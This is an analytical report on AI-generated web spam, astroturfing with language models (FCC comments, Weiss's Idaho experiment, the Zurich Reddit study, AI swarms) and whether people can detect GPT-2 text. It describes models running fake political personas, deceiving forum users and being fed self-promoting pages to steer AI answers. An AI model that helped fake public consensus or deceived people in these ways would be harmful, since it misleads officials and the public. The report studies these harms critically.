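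The share of low-quality pages also rose suddenly at the beginning of 2019. Bahri and colleagues suggested better text generators as one possible explanation. GPT-2 is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI published only the smallest version in February and the next one in May. The worst pages also didn't look like GPT-2 output. Bahri and colleagues thought some of the student essays might be machine-generated, but not necessarily by neural networks.

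### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

Google's spam rules used to single out automatically generated content. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (Google, 2024) replaced that rule with one against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. The new rule applies whether people, software or both made the pages. Google explained that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality content came purely from automation.

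This change was sensible because a rule against machine-written text would depend on detectors that make mistakes, and would also penalize people with good reasons to use a language model. Google's guidance for website owners describes generative AI as useful for researching a topic and giving structure to original content, and warns only against using it to make many pages that add nothing for readers. But the rule depends on the owner's intent, which Google has to guess from the pages.

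Google introduced two other rules about reputation on the same day. One covers people who buy an expired domain, such as a former medical site, and fill it with casino pages in the hope that the domain's old reputation will help them rank. The other covers outside companies that publish pages on an established site to profit from its ranking. Both tactics get around a new site's lack of links from reputable sites. Since spammers can get text for almost nothing, it makes sense for them to pay for a reputation.

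Google has had to act against spam more often since then. In August 2026 it began its third spam update of the year, which applied worldwide and to all languages (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update*). Reports indicated that the update mainly hit mass-generated text written for search engines (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). According to an attendee's notes from an event for website owners, Google said it was running more of these updates because there was much more new content than before, and that it was also using AI to catch more spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*).

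Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, describes Google research on why AI-generated spam is getting harder to catch and why filters that judge content quality may no longer be enough. The filter that Bahri and colleagues tested worked because spam pages were badly written, and current language models rarely write badly in that sense.

### How much of the web is generated

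In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The actual share is far lower but rising quickly.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their detectors' errors. In August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

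In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that only 10% of a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 were AI-generated. Both teams drew on Common Crawl and used the same open detector, so much of the gap between their estimates probably comes from their methods. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and allowed for generated pages that the detector had missed, whereas Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged without making either adjustment.

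Including old pages also lowers both figures. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these aren't a random selection, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on the method.

Measuring whole sites reveals more about web spam than measuring single pages, because it helps separate people who generate entire websites from business owners who ask ChatGPT to polish one page. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for sites whose informative text is mostly machine-written. They scored 15 pages from each site and combined the results, which makes errors much rarer than judging single pages does. Their method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. Mostly machine-written sites made up 20.9% of those they sampled from the first seven months of 2026, up from 2.0%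 in late 2022.

By late 2022, anyone had been able to download the largest GPT-2 for three years, and stronger models were available too. If people had used GPT-2 to flood the web with generated sites, as some feared in 2019, the figure should have been much higher than 2.0%. The rapid growth came after ChatGPT's release.

Not all of these sites are spam, and detection doesn't show why someone made a page, but researchers He and Govindan found signs of a commercial motive. Compared with other sites, the machine-written ones more often sold goods or services and less often belonged to a person or an organisation. They were less likely to offer subscriptions or other reasons to return, and seemed to make their money from one-off visits. Many shared an owner. These traits fit a business that depends on search traffic, although a small shop with a generated website would share some of them.

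### How much of it ranks

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which they calculated from the links between sites. AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest tier and 27.5% in the lowest. The highest tier contains a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two lowest tiers are mostly small sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain very little of the gap.

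That is roughly what one would expect if text had become easy to produce but links were still hard to get. It doesn't prove that link-based defences work, because large institutions may use language models less, and most small sites had a low PageRank long before they generated any text.

Search results are a more direct test. In June 2025 Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases and ran the articles in them through an AI detector. The detector classified 14% of all the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of generated ones. If those error rates also hold for search results, the true shares were lower, about 10% overall and 3% in first place.

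According to Axios, Graphite had also found that about half of newly published articles were AI-generated. That figure is the wrong baseline for judging whether Google was filtering out most of them, because search results also include many articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, and older pages have had more time to collect links. Graphite also compared pairs of pages for the same search phrase, one generated and one human-written, and found that the human-written page tended to rank higher. That is better evidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of the writing from the age of the page or the reputation of the site. Graphite warns that many hidden factors affect ranking. It also didn't study articles that a model drafts and a person then edits heavily, which it thinks may do better.

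The results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, are less reassuring. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched it for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models.

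Generated pages reach large numbers of people who search, even if they do worse than human-written ones. That may be good enough for someone who can make pages at almost no cost. If a generated page were a tenth as likely to rank as a human-written one but cost a hundredth as much, generating pages would still produce ten times as many ranking pages per dollar. Search engines can counter this only by penalising the whole site or its owner, so that each bad page also hurts the others. This may be why Google's rule is about the scale of production rather than the quality of a single page.

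### Steering AI-written answers

Search engines can now write answers themselves, which nobody in the 2019 debate had to consider. Google shows summaries called AI Overviews, and chatbots such as ChatGPT search the web in a similar way. The system finds pages that seem relevant, and a language model then writes an answer from them, usually with links to its sources.

A manipulator's page no longer needs many visitors if the model repeats its claims to everyone who asks. The manipulator may also need far fewer pages. A link farm needs hundreds of pages to raise one target, whereas an answer may depend on a handful of sources, and an obscure question may have only one or two. The first step still relies on search, so a page that ranks badly is less likely to be used. Graphite found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and by Perplexity, a search service built on language models, were AI-generated,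 not much more than the 14% in Google's results.

In the most common recent trick, which doesn't depend on generated text, a company publishes a list of the best products of some kind on its own website and puts its own product first, hoping that a model will repeat the recommendation. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports on an analysis of these lists by Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist. Besides the 38% fall in citations, the analysis found that 83% of the AI answers that used such a list left out the company behind it. But the other 17% named the company, which is still a good result for publishing a single page, and a reader who sees only the finished answer may not notice that the praise came from the seller.

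On 15 May 2026 Google made clear that its spam policies also cover AI-written answers in its search engine. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the change applied existing rules to these answers and added no new rules. Gizmodo quotes the revised definition of spam, which now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

Enforcing this is difficult. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) describes a Cornell Tech paper on why such manipulation is hard to stop at the source. A self-ranking list, for example, may be a single page written by a person, and every fact in it may be true. Companies have always called their own products the best, so Google has to work out whether a particular list is meant to persuade customers or to mislead a language model.

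## Fake comments and bot networks that imitate public support

People judge what others think partly from reviews, comment threads and petitions. Officials do the same when they invite comments on a proposed rule, and social media sites do it automatically by showing a post to more people when many accounts have liked or answered it. Companies, governments and pranksters can exploit these signals by faking public support, which is called astroturfing.

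### Why the number of voices matters

A repeated opinion is good evidence of public support only if the people who repeat it are independent of one another. Suppose an official wonders whether most residents support a new rule, and each supportive comment is 1.2 times as likely to arrive if they do as if they don't. After $n$ independent comments, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{majority} \mid n \text{ comments})}{P(\text{no majority} \mid n \text{ comments})} = 1.2^n \times \frac{P(\text{majority})}{P(\text{no majority})}$$

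Twenty comments from different people multiply the odds by 38. If one person wrote all twenty, they should multiply the odds by only 1.2, since they amount to a single comment. Few officials calculate anything like this, and commenters are never a random sample of residents, but a faker still benefits from this difference and so has to make each new comment look as though it came from someone new.

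That takes several kinds of work, and a text generator makes only some of it cheaper.

| What a faker needs | What it involves | How a text generator helps |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Names, addresses or accounts that seem to belong to real people | It can invent a profile, but not a real address or an old account |
| Text | A different message from each identity | It makes this nearly free |
| Posting | Sending each message from a plausible place at a plausible time | GPT-2 couldn't do this, though current models can help run accounts |
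| Amplification | Likes, shares and replies, so that a site promotes the posts | It can write replies, but likes and shares need no text |

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Most of the 2019 debate about fake consensus drew on one case, the 2017 public comments on repealing net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments between April and October 2017, a record.

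After a long investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments on repealing net neutrality were fake, the Associated Press reported (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favor of net neutrality. Investigators never found out who sent another 1.6 million supporting comments, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States.

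The industry campaign cost about 49 cents per comment. It hired lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers, to sign people up. According to the attorney general's account, quoted in Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021), the companies were supposed to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes, then ask them to join the campaign. Instead, nearly all the companies made up the responses and attached names and addresses they already had. One company copied its list from stolen data that someone had posted online.

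James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. James fined more companies in May 2023, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) described the fines as far too lenient.

Outsiders had noticed the fakes much earlier, because so many were copies. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings commentary by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports that 6% of comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of all submissions. Other comments came from templates with interchangeable phrases. In one campaign of 1.3 million comments, a sentence could begin with "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to", and each later part had its own substitutes. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions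 to Federal Public Comment Websites* gives an example with eight parts and three options for each, which produces $3^8 = 6{,}561$ versions of one sentence.

An investigator who has worked out the template can match all 6,561 versions with a single search pattern, called a regular expression, that lists the template's 24 phrases. A longer template hardly helps the faker. One with 20 parts would produce about 3.5 billion versions, but a pattern with 60 phrases would match them all.

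The text of the comments could show that they were copies, but it did not reliably show who was behind them. In 2019, Weiss described the mass-produced comments as campaigns for repeal. The attorney general later traced about 43% of the fake comments to the 19-year-old in California, whose comments opposed repeal.

Jeff Kao published his analysis of the 1.3 million comments in November 2017, but the FCC still voted 3–2 for repeal in December. Kreps and Kriner therefore give the government too much credit when they write that it foiled the manipulation only because the technology was so crude. The campaign may not have been meant to fool the agency, since an official who has already made up his mind can use a big number even if he doubts it. According to the industry's internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover".

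### Two forecasts built on the FCC case

Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, argued that if whoever faked the comments to the FCC had used GPT-2, nobody could have told that a network of bots had written them, according to Packt Hub's summary. Researchers had detected the fake comments with regular expressions, but GPT-2's text follows no template.

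In The Gradient, Stanford student Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that fake comments had previously been either mass-produced and alike or varied and written by hand, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied and realistic comments in support of anything, in response to an article or just its headline. Zelikman wrote that the danger "really isn't about spam, but about shaping the conversation". Unlike spam, which fails if the reader ignores it, a fake comment can influence someone who only skims the thread and notices which side has more people on it.

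Both forecasts were right that varied text defeats pattern matching, but repeated wording was only one sign that the FCC comments were fake. Even if every comment had been worded differently, people whose names the lead generators had used could still have said that they never wrote to the FCC. At least ten comments would still have been filed under the name of Elvis Presley, who had died forty years earlier. Millions of comments would still have arrived in bulk from a few sources, and investigators could still have read the companies' invoices and emails.

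GPT-2 wouldn't have saved the industry much money either. Loukides (2021), in *DeepCheapFakes*, calculated that GPT-3 could have written 8.5 million comments of 20 words each for $8,500, and called this a bargain compared with the campaign's cost, which he put at $8.2 million. The $8,500 is about 0.2% of even Arbel's lower figure of $4.2 million. But the campaign was paying for names with apparent consent attached, and software was already filling in the comment templates for almost nothing.

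Still, AI Village had a point about who can detect fake comments. Kao exposed a campaign within weeks using only the published comments, while the attorney general needed internal company documents and more than three years. When the text varies, outsiders lose the check they can run themselves, and detection depends on an agency, a platform or a prosecutor.

AI Village noted that many social media bots write nothing. They log in, like a post and log off so that the next bot can do the same, whereas people scroll around and stay for a while. Login times, locations and activity on the site can therefore reveal a bot even if its posts read well. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an October 2020 workshop where one participant likewise expected that platforms might have to rely on such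 metadata because the text would no longer be useful for detection.

### A thousand GPT-2 comments

Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested the idea on a real consultation in October 2019. Idaho wanted to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and needed permission from the federal government, which invited comments online. Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on comments about similar plans in 17 other states. He read 2,082 of the comments it generated and kept the best 1,001. This is close to OpenAI's estimate that about half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics were reasonable.

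A program submitted the comments over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation, and Weiss estimated that anyone could do the same for less than $100. Sending in bulk got his address blocked after 897 comments, though it's unclear whether the agency or its hosting provider blocked it. He sent the remaining 104 from other addresses, and nobody took down the first 897.

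Weiss also tested whether people could spot the fake comments. He recruited 198 online workers and first gave them six easy examples, including three of GPT-2's worst comments. Only 108 got at least five right and went on to the main test. Each of them read 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 real and 50 fake ones. They classified 49.6% correctly, about the same as guessing. They judged 69% of the fake comments and 67% of the real ones to be written by humans.

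Some real comments looked fake. A few began with "[Insert Comment Here]", probably because people had copied a campaign's form letter and forgotten to delete the instruction. Fewer than half of the readers believed a person had written the real comment "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL." By contrast, every reader who saw one GPT-2 comment, written as if by a physician and health educator, thought it was human.

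Readers in the test had a harder task than an agency would in one respect. They saw only 20 comments and spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each, while an official can compare all 1,810. Two of the comments that Weiss prints open with the same 20-word sentence, so GPT-2 didn't eliminate all repetition. But this would be weak evidence of fraud, because thousands of real people send in form letters from advocacy groups.

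The harm such comments could do depends on what officials use them for. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that American law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that agencies focus on the arguments. A thousand versions of one argument should then count no more than one. But such comments still create work, because an agency can throw out duplicates and nonsense but has to consider relevant comments, and GPT-2's were often relevant.

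The fake comments also contained invented evidence. One, written as if by a social worker with 35 years' experience, described families whose medication had stopped. Courts had already blocked similar plans in three states because officials had failed to consider comments on how the changes would undermine Medicaid's purpose. In such cases, invented testimony could do more damage than a large number of fake opinions.

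Weiss put an identifying tag on every fake comment, told the agency about them on the first working day after the consultation closed, and withdrew them all. The agency later said it had added safeguards because of his study but wouldn't describe them, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023). Weiss recommended puzzles that are hard for software to solve, and codes sent to a commenter's phone or email. He advised against blocking internet addresses because this hadn't stopped him and could shut out people who share a connection.

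### Letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner ran a larger experiment in 2020 with GPT-3. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and GPT-3 wrote new ones based on them. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by the model, and compared how often each kind got a reply. They reasoned that a busy office wouldn't answer a letter that was obviously robotic.

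Overall, the response rate for GPT-3's letters was only 2 percentage points lower than for human-written ones. The rates were nearly the same on gun control and health care, and legislators answered GPT-3's letters on education slightly more often, though chance could explain that. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the response rate for GPT-3's letters was about 4 points lower.

The letters that failed contained odd mistakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that a legislator's office wrote back to say it was confused and to ask whether Rebecca was really her name. Kreps and Kriner thought such mistakes would force a manipulator to have someone check every letter. That was a fair point about GPT-3, but it no longer holds because current models rarely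 make mistakes this simple.

A reply is also a weak measure of influence. It shows that an office thought the email worth answering, but it doesn't show whether the legislator's opinion changed. The students' letters didn't come from concerned constituents either, so the experiment compares two kinds of fake letter. A person could already fool a legislature with a few hundred fake letters, but GPT-3 made it possible to send tens of thousands, each different, without hiring students to write them.

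The more lasting damage may be to honest letters. Kreps and Kriner argue that officials have long paid attention to mail because writing it takes effort, so a letter shows that the sender cares. If a machine can write a letter in a second, a letter no longer shows this, even when a real constituent sends it.

### Campaigns aimed at regulators

By 2025, companies were selling this kind of help openly. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, had spent nearly two years on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It normally gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. In June 2025, the board rejected them 7 to 5.

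Reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Their article in Government Technology, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that the district's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

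Three out of five is alarming, but five people is a tiny sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the true share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which is believable. It's also unclear how the campaign used AI. The company's software can help people write individual letters instead of sending a form letter, but nobody has established that a model wrote these. Planning Magazine reports only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails, which is a more cautious claim than the headline's.

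Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The campaign's organizer said almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules. If two members had changed sides, the result would have been reversed, and there's no way to tell which of these pressures mattered to the members.

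California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). A business-backed group in the San Francisco Bay Area had used a similar platform, Speak4, to email another air regulator.

These platforms blur the line between genuine and fake comments, which was fairly clear in 2017. Sending a letter in the name of someone who never agreed to it is fraud, whoever wrote the text. But when a resident opposes a rule and lets software write the letter, the opinion is genuine, and the software may have helped someone with poor English or little time. Even so, 20,000 individually worded letters look like far more effort than 20,000 copies of a form letter, even if each took one click, so officials who give extra weight to original wording will overestimate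 how strongly people feel.

Much of the known manipulation still needs no text. In 2023, the British health department consulted the public on youth vaping and a ban on smoking for future generations. The department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to bots, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which summarizes a study in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Every flagged response consisted of multiple-choice answers, although newspapers called the bots AI. All but two answered the same three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

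University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the bot responses would have changed the overall result if the department had counted them. The department left them out, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The researchers couldn't check how the department had classified the responses or find out who was responsible for the bots.

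In the United States, it was even easier to inflate the number of public comments. Until September 2026, the federal comment website asked people who attached a file how many others it represented, and added whatever they typed, up to 999,999, to the public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised the count for one proposal from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a controversial plan to change how the government awards grants, but the real number was about 164,000. Journalists and politicians who look only at the total can be misled even when none of the comments are fake.

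### An unannounced experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. For several months, researchers at the University of Zurich used multiple accounts to post arguments there that language models had written, without telling anyone. The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before posting it.

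The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to iAfrica, the researchers had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

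According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, a draft of the study put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas. The researchers wrote that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. However, people who aren't looking for bots are unlikely to report them, and the researchers screened every comment before posting it.

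The persuasion figure is harder to use. A delta is a public gesture in a forum for people who want to hear the other side, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later. Some of the effect may also have come from the invented life stories, since a person who lied about being a rape victim might have been more persuasive too. The experiment tested single replies to single users, not a crowd of accounts agreeing with one another, so it is only indirect evidence about fake consensus.

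The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was too important not to study. The university at first agreed that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Critics replied that an experiment on people needs their consent, and that the forum depends on its users believing they are talking to people. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving its users.

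The critics had the better case. Weiss had also deceived people, but he told the agency which comments were his and could withdraw them before it used them. The researchers couldn't undo the conversations people had already had with an invented rape survivor. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes, which weren't binding, and Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers hadn't followed them. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, and the team decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Other researchers therefore can't properly check the most quoted result.

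### AI swarms

A faker in 2019 could have used GPT-2 to write posts, but people or simple scripts still had to run the accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider what happens when models do that too. The 22 authors, whose article appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that

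- keep the same identities and memories over time,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to how people and platforms react,
- need little human supervision, and
- can operate on several platforms.

This threatens the defense that AI Village had relied on. Platforms usually find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence, for example by posting at the same times or sharing the same links. Agents with different personalities, interests and daily routines could avoid such similarities. An expert in counter-espionage told Loukides that "non-existent people don't cast a digital shadow", but these agents could build up a history over months.

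Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about independence. Averaging many people's judgments often gives a better answer than asking an expert, but only if their errors differ. If the errors of $n$ equally accurate people have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 10. A swarm could therefore spoil a crowd's judgment without outnumbering it. It would be enough for real people to see the same artificial majority and lean slightly towards it, and some of them would pass the message on themselves.

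Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and many of their examples are of what swarms could do. Companies that develop language models have reported more modest operations. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The campaigns had used its models to write comments and articles and to invent profiles for fake accounts, but OpenAI saw no sign that this had significantly increased their audience. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political personas. Claude wrote for them and decided when each should comment, like or share, which comes close to the definition of a swarm. None of the service's posts went viral. Neither company can see what people do with models they run on their own computers, so these reports probably miss the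 more careful operators.

Some propaganda may now be aimed at language models instead of human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few visitors. They think the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models. If so, the operators are faking a consensus in the training data, which a model may then repeat to people who have never seen the websites.

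As a defense, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor accounts for unlikely coordination rather than judge the content of posts, so that nobody has to decide what is true. They also suggest verified but anonymous accounts, an idea Zelikman discussed in 2019, though he noted that people can sell verified accounts. Requiring real names would stop more bots, but it would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues accept that these measures would not keep out every swarm, and mainly want to make running one expensive.

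### Effects on opinion

The best-known influence operation before language models was a network of fake Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 American election. It seems to have changed very little. Schroeder and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the network's posts and which detected no effects on opinions or turnout. Russia paid people to write the posts, so the text was already varied and reasonably fluent. Most of the posts never reached many people, and better writing alone wouldn't have fixed that.

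Schroeder and colleagues don't regard the operation as a complete failure, since it also aimed to spread distrust and uncertainty, and they argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held it back. They may be right, but a cheaper operation could still mostly reach the same 1%, and they offer no measurements showing that an AI-run campaign has shifted opinion across a population.

At the 2020 workshop, one participant argued that human labor might still be more cost-effective than machines for disinformation, and others strongly disagreed. They did agree that someone should measure this. The question is now largely settled for the writing itself, which current models do more cheaply than people. But a text generator does little to lower the cost of reaching people who might change their minds.

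Astroturfing is more likely to work where a few people make the decision and few others take part. Marcum and Paine note that federal consultations rarely draw 100,000 comments, and Weiss needed only 1,001 to make up the majority of those submitted in Idaho. An official may read fake comments that would have gone unnoticed on Twitter. Even so, none of the cases in Washington, California or Britain shows that fake comments changed a decision. The FCC had other reasons for its vote, the air board was under pressure from several sides, and the British government discarded the fake responses.

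Suspicion of bots can also discredit real comments. In Weiss's test, readers attributed a third of them to a bot. Officials who respond to astroturfing by trusting written comments less will ignore some sincere people, and Schroeder and colleagues expect that some manipulators will be happy to have their bots exposed for this reason. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, which are much harder to fake. But town meetings favor people who can take an afternoon off, whereas online comments were supposed to make it easier for everyone else to take part.

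## Whether readers and software could recognise GPT-2's text

A fake review or comment loses much of its value if readers or a filter can tell that a machine wrote it. In 2019 several teams tested how often readers and software could tell. Readers who weren't looking for machine-written text mostly believed it. Software caught far more of it, but also flagged too many human-written texts for a website to rely on software alone.

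### News stories that most readers believed

Sarah Kreps, who later helped run the experiment on letters to state legislators, tested GPT-2's news writing with Miles McCain in the summer of 2019. They gave the medium GPT-2 (355 million parameters) the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. About 500 people then read either the real article or one of the three. Majalla's *Not Your Father’s Bots*, a reprint of Kreps and McCain's own account, reports that 83% of readers found the real article credible, compared with 58% to 72% for the generated ones. About a quarter of those who read the real article would have shared it on social media, as would a similar proportion of those who read the least credible generated one.

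*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the full study, prints all three fakes in its appendix, and each contains a striking mistake. One mentions North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". Another gives DPRK, the abbreviation of the country's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The third makes a real congressman the chairman of a committee that doesn't exist. Kreps and McCain had tried to weed out texts with obvious errors, so the other 17 were probably worse.

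They repeated the test with the two larger models, again choosing the best stories by hand. About 75% of readers found these credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

Someone producing text in bulk can't read every story, so Kreps and McCain also ran a version of the experiment without hand-picking the stories. Each model generated 300 stories from the article's first sentence alone, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

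| Model | Hand-picked stories judged credible | Average score without hand-picking |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

Increasing the model's size from 355 to 774 million parameters made a clear difference, but the further improvement at 1.5 billion was small enough to be chance. Solaiman and colleagues report that the largest model improved mainly in its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. That helps someone who picks stories by hand more than someone who posts every output.

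The models differed more in accuracy than in believability, but accuracy mattered less to readers. One person who read a story by the medium model complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another found a story by the same model "very well researched". Kreps and McCain wrote for Brookings that readers could spot factual and grammatical errors and still conclude that a story was authentic. Several readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that the story had no human author.

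Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, concluded that people were largely unable to tell generated text from human text. The credibility ratings don't quite show that, because a reader can find a story credible without thinking about who wrote it, and might have become suspicious if asked. The readers had also just seen one or two real sentences or paragraphs from the New York Times, which must have made the stories seem more credible. But this is a realistic test of disinformation, since a propagandist could write the false opening and use GPT-2 to generate the rest. The stories did little to change readers' views on foreign policy, so people can believe a story without being swayed by it.

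Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, got a similar result with Grover, a model with GPT-2's design that they had trained on news articles. Readers rated Grover's imitations of mainstream news lower than real articles, but when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

### Asking readers who wrote it

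*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers could recognise text from the 774-million model. Readers saw the start of a text and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it, then guessed again each time the excerpt doubled in length, up to about 140 words. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were right about half the time even with the longest excerpts, no better than guessing. Weiss's readers had also done no better than guessing with the Idaho comments.

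University students who first went through ten examples together did better, at 71%, and the best of them reached 85% or more. So people could learn to recognise GPT-2's text to some extent, but they didn't all learn the same thing, since two students looking at the same text agreed only 59% of the time on average.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool for readers that colours each word of a text by how highly a language model ranks it among all the words that could have come next. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. GPT-2 mostly picks words it ranks highly, so its text is mostly green and yellow, while people use lower-ranked words more often. In GPT-2's continuation of the unicorn story, no word is purple and very few are red.

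Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool on 35 students in a class on language processing. The students classified 54% of texts correctly without the colours and 72% with them. Everyone saw the coloured texts second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the improvement. GPT-2 also generated its texts at a low temperature, which makes it choose likely words even more often and makes the colours more revealing.

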